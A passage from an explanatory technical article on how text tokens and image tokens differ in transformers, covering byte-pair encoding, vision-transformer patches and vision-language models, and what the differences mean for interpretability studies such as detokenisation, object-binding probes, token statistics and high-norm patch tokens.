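# Image tokens and text tokens: what the difference means for interpreting transformers

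## What is a token in text, and what is a token in an image?

A transformer is a neural network in which each layer takes a sequence of vectors and computes a new sequence of the same length. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017 for machine translation, and it now underlies almost all large language models and a large share of the systems that classify, describe or generate images. Each position in the sequence is a token. A token stands for a word or part of a word in a language model, and usually for a small square of the picture in an image model.

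Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes and what its internal vectors represent. They developed many of their current tools on language models and now apply them to images. Most of these tools read or alter the vectors at particular token positions, so their results depend on what a token is.

### Inside a transformer

The vector at one position after a given layer is that token's hidden state. A layer changes it in two steps. In the attention step, the layer computes for each position a set of weights over the positions in the sequence, positive numbers that sum to one, and uses them to blend information from those positions into this one. A weight is large where a "query" vector at the receiving position matches a "key" vector at the sending position. In the other step a small feed-forward network, usually abbreviated MLP, processes every position on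 its own. Both steps add their result to the vector that was already there. With *h* for the hidden states that enter a layer, and Norm for a rescaling of each vector:

*h′* = *h* + Attention(Norm(*h*))

*h*(next layer) = *h′* + MLP(Norm(*h′*))

Only attention moves information between tokens, and a mask determines which tokens each token can draw on. Under a causal mask, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, which suits a model that produces text from left to right. A model that uses a causal mask throughout is called decoder-only. Without the mask, every token can draw on every other token. This is called bidirectional attention, and a model that uses it is called an encoder.

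The interpretability tools that matter for the comparison are these:

- An attention map shows the weights with which one token, or a group of tokens, draws on the others; for an image, researchers often draw it over the picture.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to test whether those states encode some property.
- The logit lens decodes an intermediate hidden state with the model's own final output layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist.
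- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary; each direction is a feature, a candidate unit of meaning, and L0 is the average number of features active on one token.
- Ablation removes or blanks out a token or a component and measures the damage to the output.
- Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes.
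- A circuit is a set of model components that together account for the model's behaviour on a task.

Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* that interpretability methods developed for language models extend to multimodal models with moderate adjustments, particularly when researchers treat visual and textual inputs similarly. How similar the two inputs are depends on how each kind of token is made.

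### Text: merging characters into a vocabulary

A language model needs a finite list of symbols. There are too many whole words to list, and new ones keep appearing. Single characters are few enough to list, but they make sequences very long. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted a data-compression algorithm, byte-pair encoding (BPE), as a compromise between the two. Translation models of the time had vocabularies of some 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle other words, a serious defect for a language like German that forms compounds freely.

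The algorithm starts from characters and repeatedly glues together the most frequent neighbouring pair. The authors' sample program uses a corpus of four words: *low* occurs 5 times, *lower* 2 times, *newest* 6 times and *widest* 3 times. Every word begins as a string of single characters plus an end-of-word marker, written here as an underscore. That gives ten letters and the marker, 11 symbols in all. The pair *e* + *s* occurs 9 times (six in *newest*, three in *widest*). Two other pairs, *s* + *t* and *t* + *_*, also occur 9 times, and the program settles ties in favour of the pair it met first. It merges *e* and *s* into a new symbol *es*, recounts, and goes on:

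| Merge | Pair | Count | New symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + _ | 9 | est_ |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est_ | 6 | newest_ |
| 9 | low + _ | 5 | low_ |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi |

The vocabulary now has 21 entries, the 11 initial symbols plus one for each merge. The user chooses only one setting, the number of merges. Sennrich and colleagues used 59,500 merges in one system and 89,500 in another.

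To segment a new word, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the learned merges in order. *Lowest*, which is not in the corpus, becomes *low* + *est_*, matching its stem and suffix. *Newer* becomes *new* + *e* + *r* + *_*, because *e* + *r* was too rare to be merged, and *widest* becomes *wi* + *d* + *est_*. The algorithm uses frequency rather than grammar to choose merges, so only some of its pieces are meaningful.

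Each entry in the vocabulary has a number that identifies its row in an embedding table, a matrix with one row per entry and as many columns as the model's vectors have components. Training sets the table's values along with the rest of the model. Reading a text means splitting it into pieces, looking up the row for each piece and passing the rows on as a sequence. Every occurrence of *low* starts from the same row in any sentence, and only the layers above make the occurrences differ. At the other end of the model, an output layer scores every vocabulary entry as the possible next token. Current vocabularies are large. The models in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) have vocabularies of 262,000 entries, with byte-level encodings as a fallback.

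### Images: cutting a grid

An image has no equivalent of the spaces between words, and the obvious basic unit, the pixel, is too small to use as a token. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so attention between all pairs would require about 2.5 billion weights per attention map. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which reduces the number of tokens by cutting the image into squares and treating each square as a token.

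For an image of height *H* and width *W* and squares of side *P*, the number of patches is *N* = *HW*/*P*². A 224 × 224 image cut into 16 × 16 squares gives a grid of 14 × 14, hence 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values apiece, 768 numbers. The model writes these out as one long list and multiplies the list by a learned matrix **E**, which turns it into a vector of the model's own width (768 components in the smallest of the original ViTs, 1,024 in the next). The sequence that enters the first layer is

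[ class token; patch 1 × **E**; patch 2 × **E**; … ; patch 196 × **E** ] + position vectors

The position vectors mark where each patch came from, since attention by itself ignores order. Dosovitskiy and colleagues saw no significant gain from encoding row and column over numbering the patches along a line, with one learned vector per number. At the start of training, the vectors for numbered patches carry no information about the grid, so the model has to learn from data that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1.

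The class token (CLS) is a learned vector added to the start of the sequence, and it does not come from the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues took the idea from BERT, an earlier text encoder. Attention moves information from the patches into the class token, and the classifier uses only that token's final hidden state, not those of the 196 patches. Some later vision transformers add more tokens without image content, called registers.

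Looking up a text token's embedding and projecting an image patch are the same algebraic operation, since both multiply a list of numbers by a learned matrix. For vocabulary entry number *i*, the list is all zeros except for a one in place *i*, so the multiplication returns row *i* of the embedding table. For a patch, the list contains its pixel values. The two cases differ in how many lists are possible. The toy vocabulary above allows 21 and Gemma 4's allows 262,000, while the number of possible 16 × 16 patches, with 256 brightness levels per colour value, has 1,850 digits. Pixels are strictly speaking discrete too, so the usual contrast between discrete text and continuous images is really about whether the set of possible inputs is small enough to list.

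Researchers interpreting a text model can collect every occurrence of a subword token in a corpus and compare the hidden states, but a patch from a photograph hardly ever recurs exactly. Small changes to the input also have different effects. Slightly brightening one pixel shifts the patch's starting vector only slightly, whereas changing one letter makes the tokeniser select a different row of the embedding table or split the text differently.

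The number of tokens in an image also depends on its resolution, which has no counterpart in text. Dosovitskiy and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 16-pixel patches on 512 × 512 images. At that resolution, a picture is divided into 1,024 patches, compared with 196 for the same picture at 224 × 224.

### How an image enters a language model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together. The common design joins a vision encoder, usually a ViT, to a language model by way of a small connecting network. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, set out the procedure formally. The vision encoder turns the image into vectors **v**₁, **v**₂, and so on. A projection, often a single linear layer or a shallow MLP, maps each of them to a vector **p** of the width that the language model expects. The text goes through its tokeniser and embedding table as usual and yields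 vectors **e**. The language model then receives one sequence:

[ **p**₁, … , **p**(last visual token), **e**₁, … , **e**(last text token) ]

In the simplest version, training adjusts only the projection and leaves the vision encoder and the language model unchanged. The training data are images with captions, and the loss measures only how well the model predicts the words of the caption, not what it outputs at image positions. Nothing requires a vector **p** to match a row of the embedding table, so a visual token can lie anywhere in the space.

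Most recent models also merge neighbouring patches into a single visual token. Gemma 4's report describes the full procedure. In all but one of the Gemma 4 models, a vision encoder with bidirectional attention processes the image in patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The model then averages the encoder's outputs over blocks of 3 × 3 patches, so each visual token covers 48 × 48 pixels of the resized image. The user sets a maximum of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 visual tokens per image, and the software scales the image to fit while roughly keeping its proportions. With a maximum of 280, for example, a photograph of 1,600 × 1,200 pixels shrinks to 912 × 672, which gives 57 × 42 = 2,394 patches and, after averaging, 19 × 14 = 266 visual tokens.

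The maximum number of visual tokens affects performance more on some tasks than on others. On InfographicVQA, a test with questions about text-heavy graphics, the Gemma Team's 31-billion-parameter model scored 92.0 with up to 1,120 visual tokens and 82.8 with up to 280. On MMMU Pro, a test of college-level questions with images, the difference was only about one point.

Other VLMs cut and merge differently. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) documents LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5, *VTCBench* (2025) gives the formulas for the Qwen and Kimi families, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes Gemma 3. The area per visual token follows by division:

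| Model | Input image | Visual tokens | Pixels per visual token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 × 336 | 576 | 14 × 14 |
| InternVL3.5 | 448 × 448 | 256 | 28 × 28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL | 896 × 896 | 1,024 | 28 × 28 |
| Qwen3-VL | 896 × 896 | 784 | 32 × 32 |
| Gemma 3 | 896 × 896 | 256 | 56 × 56 |
| Gemma 4 | resized to fit | up to 1,120 | 48 × 48 |

One visual token in Gemma 3 covers as many pixels as sixteen in LLaVA-1.5. Any per-token statistic therefore needs correcting before it can be used to compare two VLMs, let alone a VLM's image positions with its text positions.

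A text token enters the language model as an unprocessed row of the embedding table, whereas a visual token from a vision encoder has already passed through that encoder's layers (27 in the larger Gemma 4 encoder), where it could take in information from any part of the picture. The visual token is therefore a hidden state from one network used as an input to another. In Qwen3-VL, some visual input also arrives after the first layer. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a two-layer MLP merges each 2 × 2 block into one visual token, and a mechanism called DeepStack also feeds visual tokens from several layers of the vision encoder into corresponding layers of the language model. *Counting Circuits* (2026) specifies that these are the language model's first three layers. If a hidden state at an image position changes between layers one and three, the cause may be the visual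 tokens DeepStack adds rather than anything the language model computed.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no vision encoder. It projects raw patches of 48 × 48 pixels (6,912 numbers each) directly into the language model with one matrix multiplication and adds position information, much as the original ViT did at its input. Each visual token therefore starts with image content from its own patch only. *NeoMME* (2026) describes a similar design in an encoder for both text and images. Its text tokens come from a lookup table, its image tokens come from a small MLP over the 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 patch, and a single transformer processes both.

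### Images as codes from a codebook

Vector quantisation gives images a vocabulary by using a codebook, a learned list of vectors. An encoder network computes a vector for each block of the image, and the tokeniser represents the block only by the number of the codebook entry that best matches that vector. At the same time, a decoder network learns to rebuild the pixels from these numbers, which pushes the codebook towards entries that preserve the look of the image.

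Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) used such a tokeniser in *Apertus 1.5*, an open model family from Swiss research institutions. The tokeniser assigns each block of 16 × 16 pixels one of 131,072 codes, so a 512 × 512 image becomes a grid of 32 × 32, or 1,024 tokens. The codes are added to the text vocabulary, each with its own row in the embedding table. In the sequence, an image begins with a start marker and its dimensions. The codes follow row by row, with a marker at the end of each row and an end marker after the last. The team likens a tokenised image to a text document in a language that is new to the model.

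Image codes differ from text tokens in three ways. BPE gives frequent strings long tokens and splits up rare ones, whereas an image code always covers a 16 × 16 block, whether it shows blank sky or the corner of an eye. The codes are learned from pixel reconstruction alone, with no signal about meaning. They are also less stable than text tokens. The same string always yields the same subwords, but Xu and colleagues found that running their image tokeniser in a lower-precision number format would change 7 per cent of the codes, and they decided against using that format.

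Because the codes have numbers, a model can also learn to predict them. In the first stage of its multimodal training, Apertus 1.5 predicted the next image code just as it predicted the next word. From the second stage on, it was trained to predict only text. The released models have an output layer only for text, so they accept image codes as input but cannot output them.

### Which differences belong to the token

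Text models and image models differ in several ways, not all of which come from their tokens. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, a software toolkit for interpreting vision transformers (ViTs), list the main differences: vision input is continuous and has no canonical dictionary, ViTs have a class token, their training is typically contrastive or unsupervised rather than based on next-token prediction, and their outputs need different decoding methods. (Contrastive training, as in OpenAI's CLIP, teaches a model to match images with their captions.) Joseph and colleagues also mistakenly describe vision and language transformers as sharing a decoder-only architecture. Standard ViTs are encoders, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues built theirs from a transformer encoder with global self-attention. The top-left patch in a ViT can therefore draw on the whole image from the first layer,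 whereas in a decoder-only model it could draw only on itself and a class token placed before it.

| Difference | Usual language model | Usual vision transformer | Source of the difference | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Fixed list of entries | None | Tokenisation | Apertus 1.5 has a list of image codes |
| Layout | A line of pieces of varying length | A grid of equal squares | Tokenisation; the position vectors are architecture | The original ViT numbers its patches along a line |
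| Attention | Causal | Bidirectional | Architecture | BERT reads text bidirectionally |
| Prediction target | The next token, at every position | One output per image, often from the class token | Training | Apertus 1.5 first learned to predict image codes |
| Special tokens | Markers for start, end and turns | Class token, sometimes registers | Mostly architecture | BERT has a class token too |

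Only the vocabulary and the layout depend on how the input is divided into tokens, and a different division can change them. *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026) proposes clusters of similar patches as tokens, and *Understanding the Effect of using Semantically Meaningful Tokens for Visual Representation Learning* (Kalibhat, Zarei and colleagues, 2024) uses whole objects. Video adds time as a third dimension to the grid, and its tokens are small blocks of space and time called tubelets.

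The prediction target probably matters as much to interpretability as anything in the table. A language model must make a usable prediction at every position of its training text, so each final hidden state must decode into vocabulary entries. A ViT trained to classify must produce only one answer for all 196 patches. If the hidden state at a patch of fur decodes into "cat", that is a by-product of training, since the loss has no term for it.

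The attention mask can also vary while the tokens stay the same, most clearly in VLMs. *HIVE-Bench* (2026), a test of visual representations for robot control, uses language models with causal attention and places the image before the instruction, so the hidden states at the image positions cannot depend on the instruction. Gemma 3's mask is causal except that image tokens can attend to one another in both directions. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares Gemma 3 with a related model, T5Gemma 2. Both use the same vision encoder and turn an 896 × 896 image into the same 256 visual tokens. Gemma 3 places these tokens in a decoder's prompt, whereas T5Gemma 2 places them in a bidirectional encoder, where image positions can also attend to the words that come after them.

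## Does a patch carry meaning the way a piece of a word does?

Many subwords are as ambiguous on their own as a plain blue image patch. A common view, however, holds that text tokens mean something by themselves and that image patches often do not. Kalibhat and colleagues illustrate this view with a photograph of a dog by the sea. Each word of the caption has its own meaning, while some of the patches, viewed alone, could just as well show blue marble or brushed metal. But this example splits the caption at its spaces, whereas language models split text into subwords, so the fair comparison is between patches and subwords.

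### How language models reassemble words

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives a worse example from the older Llama 2, which splits "northeastern" into *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*, none of which means north or east. Llama 2 also splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four.

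A model that handles such words properly must combine the pieces somewhere, which researchers call detokenisation. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for this process in Llama 2 7B. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words, keeping tokens that typically begin or end words in those positions. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish words from nonwords using the hidden state of the last token. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first layers and reached 89 per cent at layer 13. With the second-to-last token, accuracy reached only 61 per cent, so the signal depends on the word being complete.

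Kaplan and colleagues tested which word a hidden state represents by taking the hidden state of a multi-token word's last token and inserting it into a new prompt, in place of a word the model was told to repeat twice. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the correct word in 64 per cent of cases. For 22.6 per cent of the words, no layer worked. The model may never assemble those words, or this prompt may fail to elicit them.

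Feucht and colleagues found a side effect of this process when they trained linear probes to identify the current token, or one of its neighbours, from a hidden state. At the last token of a multi-token word or a name, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply within the first layers, both for the preceding tokens and for the token itself. Other tokens showed no such drop. By the middle of the network, then, the token *astern* is hard to recover from its own hidden state. The effect is less useful for detecting words. When they used it to extract a list of the words and phrases that Llama 2 7B treats as units, 45 per cent of the entries from Wikipedia text were multi-token words or names, but the list missed more than 98 per cent of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama 3 8B, only 5 per cent of the entries were words or names.

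These experiments show where whole words become readable, but not which components assemble them. Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested the components' roles with activation patching in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They artificially split words that have their own vocabulary entry, then compared the last piece's hidden state near the end of the network with the intact word's. The cosine similarity between the two states (1 for vectors that point the same way) measures how well the model has rebuilt the word. In Llama 2 7B, the similarity is 0.94 for *fo* + *lder* but only 0.51 for *fo* + *od*.

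Their design uses pairs of one successful and one failed split:

- In *po* + *or* (successful) and *err* + *or* (failed), the last piece is the same, so the difference must come from the earlier piece. Copying one attention output, in the network's second layer, from the successful run into the failed one closed 53 per cent of the gap between them on average.
- In *fo* + *lder* and *fo* + *od*, the first piece is the same. Copying the attention output closed 1 per cent of the gap, and copying the MLP output of the same layer closed 53 per cent.

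Attention thus brings information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the MLP combines the two. Busigin and Pinter found that attention and the MLP play the same roles in twelve models. Longer words need a few more layers. In Llama 2 7B, the hidden state at the last piece carries most of the necessary information by layer 2 for words split into two pieces, and by layer 6 for words split into six. The positions in between pass information along and may also hold partial words. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to assemble a word's prefixes one after another before the whole word.

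When the model fails to assemble a word from its pieces, its predictions change. If "advanced" is split into *ad* + *vanced*, Llama 2 continues much as it does after the intact word, with "technology" for example. If it is split into *advance* + *d*, Llama 2 predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the *d* were the start of "draft" or "diet".

The two studies disagree about what the MLP does. Kaplan and colleagues describe an inner lexicon from which the MLP layers retrieve whole words. In 85 per cent of the words they examined, an MLP layer wrote the word's concept into the hidden state before the word became readable there. Busigin and Pinter argue against a discrete lookup because the similarity to the intact word rose smoothly as they scaled the MLP's output up from zero. This is weak evidence, since multiplying a vector by a growing factor would probably change the similarity gradually even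 if the MLP had looked the vector up. Their method also excludes words that have no single-token form, such as "northeastern", and the mechanism remains untested for those words.

### Is the last piece always the one that counts?

All of these experiments used decoder-only models, in which only the last piece of a word can draw on all the others. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) also studied text encoders, including a bidirectional one, in image generators, which turn a prompt into hidden states and then draw a picture from them. They ran the full prompt through the encoder, kept the final hidden state of a single token, replaced all the others with those of meaningless padding, and generated a picture. The word "pelican" was split into *pe*, *lic* and *an*, and the generator drew a pelican when they kept the hidden state of *lic*, but not when they kept that of *pe*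 or *an*.

In 89 per cent of cases, at least one token was enough to produce the whole item, a word or a longer name. Usually only one or two tokens could do this. "Gate" alone yields San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge. Among items of two or more tokens, 52 per cent of the tokens did not produce the item. Deleting those tokens almost never spoiled a correct picture, and the share of prompts with a wrong picture fell from 16.5 to 13 per cent. A vision-language model judged the pictures and agreed with human annotators in about 93 per cent of the cases they checked.

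The position of the informative token depended on the attention mask. In T5, a bidirectional encoder, it could be anywhere in the item. In Gemma, which has a causal mask, it was consistently the last token. CLIP's text encoder is also causal, but it concentrates most of the meaning in a separate summary token. Whether a word's meaning ends up at its last token therefore depends on the model's architecture.

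Meaning also usually stays within the item. In "a green dog", the token *dog* carries no visual information about green. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues found that content from one item reached another in about 11 per cent of pairs. This sometimes caused errors, as in "a pool by a table", where the token *pool* produces a pool table.

### Which patches belong together?

A subword may be only part of a word, but in the usual tokenisers it never contains parts of two words separated by a space. Image patches are cut on a grid that doesn't follow the boundaries of objects. A large object covers dozens or hundreds of patches, and a patch on its outline also shows whatever lies behind it. Researchers who need one label per patch therefore have to choose a label for patches that show more than one thing. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a preprint by an independent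 researcher, labels each patch by majority vote among its pixels. Neighbouring patches tend to have similar features, since a photograph changes gradually across most of its surface.

If a vision transformer represents objects at all, it has to relate patches to one another. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether the hidden states of two patches reveal that both belong to the same object. They trained several probes on ADE20K, a collection of photographs with hand-drawn object outlines. With *x* and *y* for the two hidden states, *σ* for a function that turns any number into a probability, and *w*, *W*₁, *W*₂ and *b* for learned values, the main two are:

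linear: *σ*(*w*·*x* + *w*·*y* + *b*)

quadratic: *σ*((*W*₁*x*)·(*W*₂*y*) + *b*)

The quadratic probe projects each patch to a shorter vector and compares the two by a dot product, much as attention compares queries with keys. It clearly beat the linear probe. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model stores the relation in quadratic form, but the linear probe could hardly have succeeded on any model, because it only gives each patch a score and adds the two scores. With two patches of a dog and two of a cat, the dog–dog and cat–cat pairs have the same total score as two dog–cat pairs made from the same four patches. A linear probe that rates both matching pairs as "same object" must therefore rate at least one mixed pair that way too.

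A better test compares the quadratic probe with one that first assigns each patch to an object and then checks whether the assignments match. That probe also did worse, so comparing two patches directly recovers information that is lost when assigning each patch to an object separately.

Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6 per cent of the time. Against that baseline, Li and colleagues report these results for four large models:

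| Model | Training | Best accuracy | Points above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Match different views of one image, without labels | 90.2% | 17.6 |
| Supervised ViT | Classify images | 84.2% | 11.6 |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 82.9% | 10.3 |
| MAE | Reconstruct hidden parts of the image | 76.3% | 3.7 |

Li and colleagues resized the images so that every model divided them into the same patches. The spread from 76.3 to 90.2 per cent therefore cannot come from tokenisation, and training is the most likely cause.

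They also made a test image with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2's early layers, the probe grouped patches that looked alike, such as red surfaces. In the middle layers it separated the objects, even the identical cars, and towards the last layers it increasingly treated all the red cars as one.

The signal appears to have some use inside the model. Li and colleagues took the part of each patch's hidden state that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of an image. The score for outlining individual objects dropped from 35.1 to 28.2, and DINOv2's training loss rose. The signal correlated only weakly with attention weights, at 0.16 and 0.20 in the two cases shown. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance, and they tested only segmentation.

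Singal points out a weakness in the accuracy figure. Two random patches of one object usually lie close together, so a probe can score well by linking neighbours. He measured how the probability *P* of a "same object" answer, for pairs that really do share an object, changes with the distance *d* between the patches:

*P* = *a* × e^(−*d*/*λ*) + *c*

For DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2) on the COCO photographs, this probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The length scale *λ* was about 5.5 patches and the floor *c* was about 0.43, so the probe slightly favoured the wrong answer for distant patches. CLIP gave a similar curve. On ADE20K, the probe correctly linked 97.5 per cent of same-object pairs in objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6 per cent in objects of 64 patches or more.

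Singal concedes that similarity between neighbouring patches would produce roughly the same decline with distance. His more informative result is that, even at equal distances, the probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. The gap was 5 or 6 points for a classifier that used only the similarity of the patches' features. So part of what looks like knowledge of individual objects is knowledge of their class. Li and colleagues' result with identical cars comes from a single constructed image and does not outweigh this evidence.

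When a language model with a causal mask assembles a word from its pieces, it usually ends up with a vector at a known position that stands for the whole word. For object binding in vision transformers, the evidence is for a relation between pairs of patches, which weakens with distance. The closest mechanism in text may be one that Li and colleagues compare it to. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that language models link an attribute such as "lives in Shanghai" to its subject, "Alice", through a small code added to the hidden states.

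### Do image tokens have the statistics of a language?

Word frequencies follow Zipf's law. A word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is its rank in a list ordered from most to least common. The second most common word occurs about half as often as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (Berman and Stapleton, 2026) shows that byte-pair encoding moves token frequencies towards this law as the number of merges grows.

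The comparison requires image tokens that recur, so Chan, Corona and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Language of Visual Tokens*, used codebook tokenisers like the one described for Apertus 1.5. They ran five such tokenisers, with 1,024 to 16,384 codes, on standard image collections, read the codes row by row, and compared them with captions in many languages.

Their abstract says that visual languages follow Zipf's law, but the results in the body are more qualified. Single codes do not follow it, since most of them occur about equally often. Sequences of three or more codes fit better. The mean log-likelihood of the fitted law, where higher is better, rises from −9.72 for single codes to −3.53 for triples, and from −4.03 to −2.92 in the captions. This improvement is weak evidence of a shared vocabulary, because many of the longer code sequences occur only once.

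Entropy makes the evenness easier to see. It is the average number of bits per token that an ideal code would need, given how often each token occurs, and it is highest when all tokens are equally common. Chan and colleagues compared it with the cost of giving every token a code of the same length, and measured how much space Huffman coding saves by giving frequent tokens shorter codes:

| | Entropy (bits) | Fixed-length code (bits) | Saved by Huffman coding |
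|---|---|---|---|
| Image codes | 10.7 | 11.0 | 2.9% |
| Caption tokens | 8.9 | 13.8 | 34.9% |
| Pairs of image codes | 18.1 | 18.7 | 3.2% |
| Pairs of caption tokens | 13.5 | 16.3 | 16.9% |

The table is not enough to support Chan and colleagues' conclusion that images reuse little structure and that their codes probably have no real grammar. Huffman coding of single tokens does not depend on their order, and the version with pairs covers only horizontal neighbours, because the codes are listed row by row.

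Chan and colleagues also tested grammar directly, using a program that infers nested phrase rules from examples. They measured how well the rules predict a sequence by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options left at each token. Perplexity was 25 for English captions and 672 for images from the same collection. Part of that gap existed before training, because the untrained grammar was also much worse on images. Training reduced perplexity by 99.6 per cent on captions and 95.8 per cent on images. The method's memory needs grow so fast with sequence length that they had to use thumbnails of 64 × 64 pixels, which they report as 32 codes each. This type of grammar also builds phrases from adjacent tokens, but flattening an image into a sequence puts vertically adjacent patches a whole row apart. The result is good evidence that a grammar made for sentences suits image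 codes badly, but much weaker evidence that images lack structure.

The study claims that codes mostly represent parts of objects, such as a leg, rather than whole objects or smaller details. The evidence is how often one could guess the right label from the code alone. For the tokeniser of Chameleon, a multimodal model, this is 4.4 per cent for parts, 2.5 per cent for wholes and 1.7 per cent for sub-parts. These figures are low, and parts rank last for all five tokenisers on a second measure, the share of uncertainty about the label that a code removes. A single code evidently carries little information about the object at any level.

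Zipf's law is a poor test of meaning, because random typing produces almost exactly the same pattern of word frequencies as a real language. Berman and Stapleton cite a derivation for random text in which every character is equally likely. The "words" in such text follow a power law with exponent ln(*V* + 1)/ln *V* for *V* characters, which is 1.01 for an alphabet of 26. Byte-pair encoding also pushes frequencies towards the law, so some of the contrast between text and images reflects how people built the two vocabularies.

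These figures all concern codebook tokens. Most VLMs use continuous patch vectors, which must be sorted into groups before anyone can count their frequencies. Chan and colleagues left that to later work.

### One dog, in a caption and in a photograph

Kalibhat and colleagues use the caption "A scenic view of the sea with a dog in front". If each of its eleven words has its own vocabulary entry, one token in eleven is *dog*. Suppose the photograph measures 224 × 224 pixels and the dog fills a rectangle 64 pixels wide and 80 high. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, the dog covers 4 × 5 = 20 patches if it lines up with the grid. If it moves 8 pixels to the right and 8 down, it touches 5 × 6 = 30 patches, of which 12 show only dog and 18 also show background. A real dog is not a rectangle, so the share of mixed patches would be higher.

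The count also changes with the model. The dog takes up about a tenth of the picture, which gives these approximate numbers:

| Input | Tokens in total | Tokens' worth of dog |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | 11 | 1 |
| ViT, 224 × 224 pixels, 16-pixel patches | 196 | 20 |
| DINOv2 as Li and colleagues ran it | 1,369 | 140 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 576 | 59 |
| Gemma 3 | 256 | 26 |

A claim about "the dog token" is clear enough for the caption. If the animal were a pelican, the word would be split into three tokens and the author would need to say which one they meant, a choice the attention mask would help to settle. For the photograph, the phrase has no definite meaning until someone states a rule for choosing patches. Suppose a sparse autoencoder feature is active on exactly the 12 patches that show only dog. The feature is active on all the dog tokens if the rule counts only those patches, but on 40 per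 cent of them if it counts every patch the dog touches.

The choice also affects sample size. A hundred photographs of dogs could give 3,000 hidden states, whereas a hundred captions with the word "dog" give a hundred, each from a separate sentence. But the 3,000 still come from only a hundred dogs, and neighbouring patches of the same dog are far from independent observations. Averaging over patches also gives large dogs more weight than small ones, which doesn't happen when averaging over the word *dog*.

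## Does the model keep a patch's information at the patch's own position?

Counting the patches that show a dog is useful only if the hidden states at those positions describe the dog. Researchers make the same assumption when they draw a heat map over a photograph by computing a number from the hidden state at each position and colouring the matching square of the image. But the square shows only the pixels that the hidden state started from, before it passed through many layers.

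Nothing in the architecture guarantees that the information at a patch's position still corresponds to that patch in later layers. Attention can bring in information from anywhere in the picture, and later layers can cancel or outweigh what the patch itself contributed. Where the training loss has no term for individual patches, the network can also use a patch's position for something else with little effect on the loss. A language model is more constrained because it must make a prediction at every position.

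### Patches with very long vectors

The evidence for this goes back to *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023). DINOv2 beat its predecessor DINO on most tasks but did surprisingly badly with LOST, a method that locates objects from a ViT's features without labels. DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots on empty background, and the tokens at those spots had final hidden states with about ten times the norm of the others.

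In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a norm (vector length) below 100, but a small, clearly separate group had much higher norms. Darcet and colleagues chose a cutoff of 150 by eye, and 2.37 per cent of tokens exceeded it, which would be about 32 tokens per image on a grid of 37 × 37 patches. These high-norm tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

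High-norm patches also tend to appear where neighbouring parts of the image look alike. Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours right after the first projection, before any attention. The patches that later became high-norm closely resembled their neighbours, as patches of clear sky do. They were also more common near the edges of the picture, where photographs mostly show background.

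To find out what these tokens contain, the team trained linear probes on single tokens. Two probes tested for local information, by predicting the token's place in the grid and by reconstructing its pixels. A third classified the whole image from one randomly chosen token:

| Probe | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid position, correct | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
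| Average distance from true position | 0.79 | 5.09 | – |
| Pixel reconstruction error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), correct | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft types, correct | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Car types, correct | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

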